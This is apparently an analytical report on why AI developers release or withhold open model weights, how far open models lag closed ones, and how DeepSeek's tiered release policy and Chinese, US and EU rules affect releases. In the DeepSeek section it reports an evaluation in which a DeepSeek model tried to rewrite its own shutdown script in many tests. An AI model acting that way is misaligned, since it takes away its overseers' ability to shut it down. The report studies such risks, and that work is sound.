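A source told Lu (2026), in *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, that Lin's departure had more to do with Alibaba's practice of having teams compete on the same project than with a defeat for the company's supporters of openness. In a memo reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), the chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised to keep the open-source strategy.

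Alibaba's later decisions don't fit either side of the dispute. In the spring it kept its best models closed and began charging for its coding tool, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes. Yet it released its first open Max model in August, five months after Lin resigned. That model's licence looks like a compromise. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, companies that sell the model as a service, or build certain work assistants on it, reportedly need a separate licence once their revenue exceeds $50 million in twelve months. In November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

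Pressure from investors might explain the closures, since the Financial Times reports that investors had become less interested in benchmark scores and more interested in revenue. If so, companies should become less open when they sell shares to the public, but Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and was still publishing its flagships' weights that August. OpenAI and Anthropic had been closed for years before they prepared to list.

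### The open letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials floated banning US companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter defending open weights. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* names Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first to sign. RedMonk's list of early signers also includes IBM, Dell, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Anthropic did not sign.

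The table lists Nvidia and the eight American and European developers from the earlier count, along with each one's response to the letter. The later signers come from the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

| Company | Main business | Letter | Latest flagship, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed at once | Open |
| Meta | Advertising | Signed at once | Closed |
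| Mistral | AI models | Signed at once | Open |
| Google | Advertising and cloud | Signed within days | Closed |
| OpenAI | AI models | Signed within days | Closed |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | On the later list | Open |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Rockets and satellite internet | On the later list | Closed |
| Anthropic | AI models | Did not sign | Closed |
| Thinking Machines | AI models and training tools | Not on the later list | Open |

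Axios concludes that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open weights. The list of signers largely supports this, since it includes chipmakers, cloud companies and many firms, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, that earn money by hosting open models. OpenAI is the main exception, since it relies on selling access to closed models.

But the letter is poor evidence of what companies will publish, because they give up much less by signing it than by giving away a flagship. It is good evidence of which laws they want, since it asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions", but it doesn't commit any signer to release anything. It also recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using smaller models for everything else, which OpenAI and Google could accept without changing what they sell. Of the six signers in the table that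 also appear in the earlier count, only Mistral had an open flagship at the time, and only Amazon has joined it since. Thinking Machines publishes its weights but isn't on the list of signers, though it helped found an alliance for open models that Nvidia launched the following Monday.

### Safety or self-interest

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because the developer can't withdraw or update them. According to RedMonk, Anthropic has consistently said this worries it more than the competition does. Nvidia replied that people can misuse closed models too, and that defenders need models they can inspect and run themselves.

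Both positions suit the companies that hold them, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones. This doesn't make either argument wrong, and executives may sincerely believe something that is also profitable. To tell the motives apart, an observer needs decisions in which safety and revenue favor different choices.

Anthropic declined to offer its model Mythos to the general public because it feared that attackers would use it to find and exploit software flaws. This presumably cost it sales, so it is some evidence that the concern is sincere. But the decision was about who could use a closed model, so it doesn't show why Anthropic withholds weights. Its oldest models would be a better test. Many downloadable models are now far stronger than the first Claude, so publishing its weights would add little danger and cost little revenue. Anthropic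 still hasn't published them, and neither safety nor revenue explains this well. It may not want to reveal how it trained the model.

A developer could provide clearer evidence of why it withholds weights by announcing in advance which test results would make it do so. If a commercially valuable model then passed those tests and the developer still kept the weights closed, safety would be a poor explanation.

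Open developers now also give safety reasons for delaying the release of weights. Zhipu says it will publish GLM-5.4 after "necessary safety hardening", but the delay also makes it the only seller for some weeks. RedMonk thinks delays used to be mostly for safety reviews and are now more likely to be commercial. Outsiders could check a developer's stated reason by testing whether the model's dangerous abilities changed during the delay. For example, Moonshot's removal of hacking data should have changed those of K3.1 Pro. They could also compare many releases to see whether the most dangerous models or the best-selling ones have the longest delays.

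### Which explanation predicts best

The table compares how well these explanations fit the 34 clear cases from 2019 to 2026. Each rule predicts an open flagship if the description fits the developer and a closed one if it doesn't. The last column uses only the latest clear case from each of the fourteen developers, which gives more weight to current policy. Google, Meta, Amazon, Alibaba and ByteDance count as having a large complementary business.

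| Predict "open" if the developer | Correct out of 34 cases | Correct out of 14 latest cases |
|---|---|---|
| (Always predict "closed") | 20 | 7 |
| Is behind the frontier | 18 | 10 |
| Has a large complementary business | 16 | 4 |
| Is Chinese | 20 | 9 |
| Is behind and mainly sells models | 21 | 12 |
| Is outside the US and mainly sells models | 23 | 12 |

Of the explanations considered, having a large complementary business predicts release worst. The five companies with such businesses released the weights of their flagship models in 5 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for the rest. These figures somewhat understate the explanation's accuracy because they leave out Nvidia and IBM, which sell other products and publish their models. With both included, predicting that only companies with large complementary businesses release weights would be correct in 18 of 36 cases, still less often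 than always predicting "closed".

Location and type of business together predict release best. Developers outside the United States that mainly sell models tend to publish them. Adding rank makes this rule slightly worse, because it would then miss Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro. The theory of complements predicts the opposite effect for type of business, with companies that have other products to sell being more likely to release. Those companies probably release less because their other businesses already give them customers. Alibaba and ByteDance can sell a closed model to companies that already use their clouds, and OpenAI and Anthropic can sell theirs directly to American businesses. Zhipu and Moonshot have neither advantage. Li told aiproem, in *First Chinese LLM to IPO*, that Zhipu has no cloud services like those of its larger rivals, so the model itself has to be the selling point.

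The combined rule gets only three more cases right than always predicting "closed", and it was found by trying several rules on cases whose outcomes were already known. It also can't predict when a company will change its policy, because Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were Chinese companies that mainly sold models both before and after they began releasing weights. By Li's own account, the example of R1 better explains Zhipu's timing. The rule predicts that Zhipu and MiniMax will have posted the weights of GLM-5.4 and M4 by early 2027, which will be its next test.

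## How long do open weights take to match closed models?

Forecasting what people will be able to download requires knowing both which developers will publish and how far behind closed models their published models may be. The capability lag is the time from when a closed model reaches a level of capability to when the first open-weight model does. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten, and much of that range comes from differences in method.

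### One pair of models

Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged closed models by 64 days. The lag runs from 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, to 4 November, when Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to score at least as high as K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale.

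The lag between open-weight and closed models grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures measured on release days show the lag at its shortest. Raschka's release-day figures were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, with no clear trend. In December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

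All these figures measure how long open-weight models took to match earlier closed models. Nobody can yet know how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best closed model, and using the past lag as an estimate assumes that they will keep catching up at the same pace.

### Combining many tests into one score

Models are rarely tested on all the same benchmarks, and 60% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, therefore estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A benchmark counts as difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

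The idea comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students who have answered different exam questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), uses a simple version that works on individual questions. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI reports capability on a stretched scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as good. It should answer about 93% of the questions on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

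### Estimates of the general lag

Epoch uses ECI scores to calculate a lag for each day in a period. It takes the best open-weight model available that day, finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better, and counts the days since. To judge significance, it re-estimates the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as matching an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these re-estimates.

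This test is generous to open-weight models because it doesn't require their main score to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, but with that requirement it would have been six. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a rise of 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to the six-month figure.

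An earlier calculation by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, put open models three months and about 7 points behind closed ones. The gap in points has since varied. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 and several other strong open-weight models. The frontier has also sped up, rising from about 159 points in late April to 174 by early November, so the same gap in points now represents less time.

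Other estimates use different tests. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model, made by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), with GPT-5.2. Another 2026 comparison used 17 benchmarks, eight of which have questions that aren't public. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 60% correct, and an open-weight model doing the same. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks. Mozilla used measurements by the evaluation group METR of the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans.

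| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average over 34 months | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average over five months | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| The same | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
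| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, several fields | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, on one day | 93 days |

Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months can also be expressed as a difference in task length. Mozilla assumed that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it would grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model should therefore handle tasks of about seven hours.

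The estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. The 17-benchmark comparison found that it was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and had grown since. Dborin's average lag barely changed. But on the Intelligence Index, Dborin found that the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin distrusted that line because the other benchmarks didn't support it. Raschka's measurement of the lag on that date was 93 days.

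### Coding, long tasks, vision and cyberattack

On some coding tests, open-weight models don't lag behind closed ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Developers voted on the results without knowing which model had produced them. K3 also came within half a point of Sol on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, although Mozilla notes that the companies ran most of the tests it cites.

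GLM-5.2 trails closed models by more on a private test than on a public one. In CAISI's private PortBench test, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software faults, the same three models scored 75.3%, 87.1% and 81.0%. GLM-5.2 was about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one.

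Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on short cybersecurity exercises and on simulated networks that take a long series of steps to attack. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on the short exercises and nearly seven months earlier on the networks. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence, because the institute has few such networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

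Open-weight models are weaker at professional work too. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, which tests the kind of work that experts do in their jobs. On the usual Elo scale, that means Fable 5's work would win about 63% of direct comparisons. Open-weight models also have trouble with very long documents. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 41% at finding several facts in a million-token text, compared with 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

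Open models trail closed models by about seven months in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models answer questions about 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Estimates of the lag in cyberattack capability have mostly been between four and seven months in 2026. In July, AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them test whether a model can build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had "broadly held". K3.1 Pro's weights came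 out about five months after Mythos 5.

A developer's lag can vary widely between abilities, so a single overall figure can be wrong for each of them. A week after Kimi K3 came first in front-end coding, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading closed models at building exploits.

### Do the most profitable abilities arrive later?

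If companies withhold the abilities that earn them the most, those abilities should be the last to reach open weights. A challenger that develops one of them has a reason to start charging for it too.

Coding is the best test because it has earned so much money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. RedMonk dates the turning point in closed models' usefulness to November 2025 and thinks open-weight models reached that level in April or around August 2026, depending on what counts as good enough. That is a lag of five to nine months, about the same as for furniture photos, which presumably earn very little.

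Open-weight models don't generally seem to take longer to match closed models on profitable abilities, likely in part because their developers also want paying customers and concentrate training on what those customers buy. They matched closed models at front-end coding almost at once, but are still weak at expert office work, which companies also pay for. Coding is also easier to train because success on a task is easy to check automatically. A proper test would need revenue figures for each ability, which developers don't publish.

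### Why the estimates may be wrong

Training can raise a model's scores on public benchmarks, either because the developer intends it or because the questions end up in the training data. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on the ones CAISI had committed to before seeing the results. The 17-benchmark comparison also found a much longer lag on private tests than on public ones. Real work may be more like a private test, in which case public benchmarks make open-weight models look too strong.

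Private tests have their own bias, however. To keep the questions secret, testers often avoid the developer's service and use another company's copy of the model, which may not run properly. CAISI reduced this risk by running the Chinese models itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. Small choices can still affect results, as when GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt that Zhipu recommends. AISI made no special effort to maximize open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

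Old benchmarks can hide the gap between open and closed models, because the best models all do well on them. On each of CAISI's three mathematics tests, both GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored above 95%, which leaves little room for a difference. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years on one fixed set.

Unreleased models make the true lag longer than most of these estimates. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners. Epoch AI estimated that the model's cyber abilities were about seven months ahead of the trend. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, which is reasonable for a customer choosing between products. But a measure of how much warning the world gets before an ability becomes downloadable should start from the day a developer first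 had it, and outsiders often don't know that date.

The choice of reference model can also change the lag by months. In Epoch's May 2026 data, GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored 149.94. The first closed model to score that high was GPT-5, released exactly eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.60. This was higher than GPT-5's score, so the first closed model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag fell to five months. A gain of less than two points had shortened the lag by three months, although the frontier takes about six weeks on average to improve that much. The uncertainty in each score was around ten points.

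Setting a threshold for one ability avoids some of these problems, but someone has to decide what counts as reaching it. In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models able to build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview could, "have now arrived". That suggests a lag of no more than five months. Barry's longer estimate for the same model doesn't necessarily conflict, since two models can both pass a threshold while one is much better.

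### What sets the lag

Differences in computing power may help explain why open-weight models lag closed ones. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. A developer with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer experiments.

But a follower needs much less computing power than a leader did to reach the same level. Epoch estimates that training V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, although it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. If CAISI was right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with roughly a seventh of the computing power. A shortage of chips probably lengthens the lag, but by much less than you would expect from the difference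 in chips.

Published research explains part of the saving. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, so its rivals could copy what worked without paying for the failed experiments. Followers can also learn from closed models. OpenAI didn't publish its training method for o1, but the model's preview in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length was worth the cost, and DeepSeek followed with R1.

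The remaining explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies openly distill their own models. RedMonk's examples are Google's Gemma, distilled from Gemini, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, distilled from Muse Spark. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this, and RedMonk calls the accusations "unsubstantiated".

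Heavy distillation would explain some of the evidence. Open-weight models reach a given level of performance with little computing, and they do worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why K3 was so far behind in building exploits. A developer can distil only the answers that another model gives, and closed models refuse many requests for exploits. But each of these facts has another explanation. Published research also saves computing, training towards benchmarks also produces uneven scores, and Moonshot may simply have put less work into cybersecurity.

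Other evidence suggests that distillation isn't the main cause. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so Zhipu couldn't have used it as an ordinary customer, but GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement. K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. K3 also beat Fable 5 at front-end coding about a month after Fable 5 came out. Copying a model's answers doesn't normally make the copy better than the original, although further training can.

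These facts suggest that distillation plays a moderate role. It could save a developer months in ordinary chat and coding, where closed models answer freely, but much less time where they refuse or access is restricted. If so, closed developers could lengthen the lag somewhat by detecting and blocking large-scale distillation, but open-weight developers would still catch up.

### From announcement to home computer

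The publication delay seems to be getting longer. It is typically 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often over a hundred for American ones. According to RedMonk, Meta posted some earlier Llama models on the day it announced them, but took 96 days to post Llama 3.1.

Raschka's estimates of the lag already include this delay, because he counts up to the day the weights appear. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to post the weights on 27 July, so about 11 days of K3's 95-day lag were publication delay. Other estimates measure the lag at launch, so the delay has to be added. A model that is four months behind at launch will be about four and a half months behind when its weights appear after a typical Chinese delay, or more than seven after an American delay of a hundred days. If the model improves during the delay, as Mistral Large 4 did, the released version will be less far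 behind than the announced one.

K3, like Ergo, is far too large for a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte. A top consumer graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, so K3 would need more than forty cards. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best model that could run on one server scored 10 points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that could run on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below.

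Smaller models take longer to catch up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year of the closed models' release. A capability that takes four to eight months to appear in any open-weight model would therefore take up to another four to eight months to reach a home computer. Distillation shortens this last step, and nobody can block it here, because anyone with enough computing power can run a large open-weight model and train a small one on its answers. However, the finding is more than a year old, and the largest open-weight models have grown a great deal since, so small models may now take longer to match them.

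## Can governments or safety policies stop a release?

The capability lag helps predict when an open-weight developer could have a model with a given ability, but people can download that model only if nothing blocks its release. Two new obstacles appeared in China in late 2026, when DeepSeek made publication depend on tests of dangerous capabilities and the government proposed export licences for some models.

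### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

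For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They also compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, and use the comparison to place it in one of three tiers for each risk. They don't use overall rank, because a model that trails on average could still lead in one dangerous area.

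| Tier | Model's level on that risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written internal record of that margin, approval by the committee |

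A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the red-line categories refer to a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

DeepSeek approves its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so it could sell access to an L3 model while keeping the weights private. The filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers don't come with a download, so the company leaves them out when it tests any model it plans to publish. ChinaTechNews reports that in an evaluation DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

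If DeepSeek's testers switch off the filters but don't also fine-tune away the model's refusals, they will underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the weights. For L2 models, DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards that still work after release. The most promising of these is probably removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, because a user would then have to teach the model that material.

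### Openness that depends on rivals

Under the policy, DeepSeek publishes freely while it is behind and withholds by default once it reaches the frontier, much as the challenger hypothesis would predict. The stated reason is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. For example, a model that is worse at hacking than one already on Hugging Face gives attackers little new capability.

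DeepSeek's tiers therefore depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a cyberattack test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is as dangerous as before. Moonshot has already published K3.1 Pro, so DeepSeek could now use its ordinary procedure to publish a model that is slightly worse at hacking than that model.

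If every developer followed this rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them. Each release could add little risk over the one before, but a long series could add a great deal. DeepSeek seems aware of this, since 程 lists a model's cumulative contribution to risk, as well as its marginal contribution, among the things the company will record. It isn't clear how much a high cumulative figure would count against a model in L1, which skips the red-line analysis.

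The leading closed developers can also affect DeepSeek's release decisions by slowing down. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If the frontier stopped advancing for long enough, DeepSeek's models would catch up and enter L3. Once the closed developers moved ahead again, those models would return to L2 and become easier to publish. The policy is therefore more likely to delay the release of DeepSeek's strongest models than to keep them closed permanently.

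This makes the challenger hypothesis harder to test. If DeepSeek reaches the frontier and withholds its next flagship, either the company's growing revenue or the safety policy could explain the decision. A better test would be a model that leads in profitable office work but is mediocre at hacking and biology. The policy would let DeepSeek publish that model, but under the economic argument the company would have a reason to keep it closed.

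The promise has probably not restricted DeepSeek much so far. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, so a model like it would be unlikely to reach L3 unless it was unusually strong in one of the four areas.

### Who judges the safety margin

DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews, and it hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its strongest models. 程 considers measuring that margin one of the policy's unsolved problems. DeepSeek has said which models it will compare its own with, but not which scores would cross a red line.

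One argument for leaving this to experts is that developers can train towards a published threshold. Another is that a test written in 2026 may be a poor guide to an attack that becomes possible in 2027. But expert judgment also leaves room for wishful thinking, particularly when a release is commercially important. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that they come from management, product and operations as well as security, legal, policy and model development. Some of the people who must approve a release will therefore want the product to succeed. However, DeepSeek can invite outside experts, and it requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

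The comparison with other models depends on judgment about which test to use, and a company that wants to publish has a reason to prefer the one on which its model looks weaker. DeepSeek says that each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will summarise the results, including outside evaluations, and give the reasons for publishing. Other testers can then try to reproduce the results, but the weights will already be public.

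刘 doubts that companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek wrote the policy itself and can change it. The policy's first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model in L3 and a rival is about to publish a similar one.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and need a licence to export those listed as restricted. Of the 40 additions, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine.

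The AI prohibitions are fairly narrow. They include models trained on what the government classes as core national data, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The restrictions cover more of the models that foreigners download. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that they apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, while DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the targets by rank. The draft may use both measures. A rank-based limit would adjust as the field advances, as DeepSeek's tiers do, but a size-based limit will cover more ordinary models as models grow.

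Posting weights online counts as an export under the draft, but developers would get an automatic licence for it. The ministry's spokesperson said such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company declares them. The controls would not cover technology that is already public. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are above the reported size limit, but their developers published them before the notice.

Selling access to a restricted model through an API, a website or an app does not count as exporting the model. The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. With an API, the foreign customer gets answers and the weights stay with the developer. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, though a company that uses its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence for that. The exemption also covers lightweight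 versions that run on a customer's device, which is harder to reconcile with the test because those weights do leave the country. The ministry presumably considers such small models unimportant.

These rules would make it easier to give a model to everyone than to one foreign company. A Chinese developer might have to wait for an ordinary licence before installing a restricted model in a foreign bank's data centre, but if it published the same weights, the bank could download them. This makes more sense if the government mainly wants to stop foreign companies from acquiring Chinese technology privately than if it mainly wants to prevent misuse. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes trade professor Cui Fan as saying that the list helps prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

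The rules on cyber tools could matter more for dangerous capabilities. The draft prohibits the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code, and restricts technology that helps find software flaws. If these entries cover only purpose-built hacking systems, they will miss general models such as GLM-5.3, which can already build complete exploits, but if they cover any model that can do these things, they could block the release of nearly every strong coding model. The narrow reading seems more likely, because the spokesperson stressed that the controls are precise and that companies could still freely export most AI technology. Then a general model that is good at finding flaws could still get an automatic licence.

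The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology or license it for use abroad. Releasing weights under an open licence arguably counts as licensing them for use abroad, but the registration form suits ordinary sales better. Companies must state the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, and a developer posting weights on Hugging Face can't know who will download them. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during this interim period, so the notice evidently didn't stop all releases.

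### The United States

The US government has acted more forcefully against closed models than against open ones. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal journal Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the government's actions that summer as licensing in practice, although an executive order the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

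The withdrawal was possible because Anthropic still controlled the weights and could switch off access. The same order to Moonshot would have no legal force in China, and an order to Meta or Amazon about a published model would not disable copies already downloaded. Officials could try to stop an American company before it publishes, but US export rules generally don't apply to technology its owner has made freely available to the public. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and, by the same reasoning as DeepSeek's L1, closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

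In July 2026, American officials suggested banning Chinese models, then dropped the idea the same month. The ban would have removed Chinese models from American offices and hosting firms. People could still have published or downloaded them elsewhere, and a criminal group could easily have evaded the ban.

A ban might still have reduced releases indirectly, because Chinese developers publish weights partly to reach the market it would have closed. But they would have kept their customers in the rest of the world, and a ban could have made those customers more important to them.

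### The European Union

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing certain technical documents, though they must still summarise their training data and follow copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴, which is 3% below the threshold, a gap well within the estimate's uncertainty. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

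Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to get separate permission, as the Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max licences do. A developer that adds a revenue threshold to its licence may therefore have to complete more paperwork in Europe.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can't retrieve copies already downloaded, so these powers work mainly by making developers more careful before release. They may have had some influence on DeepSeek. The four risks in its policy closely match those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the policy uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk".

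### Have states closed what companies would open?

One objection to forecasting releases from competitive position is that governments will stop companies from releasing model weights once the models become dangerous or strategically valuable, even if the companies want to release them.

There is little public evidence so far that governments or safety policies can stop a release. The US government made a company withdraw closed models, but dropped its proposal against open ones. The Chinese government has proposed a licence that it intends to grant automatically. DeepSeek's own policy is the one most likely to keep a strong open-weight developer from publishing its next flagship model.

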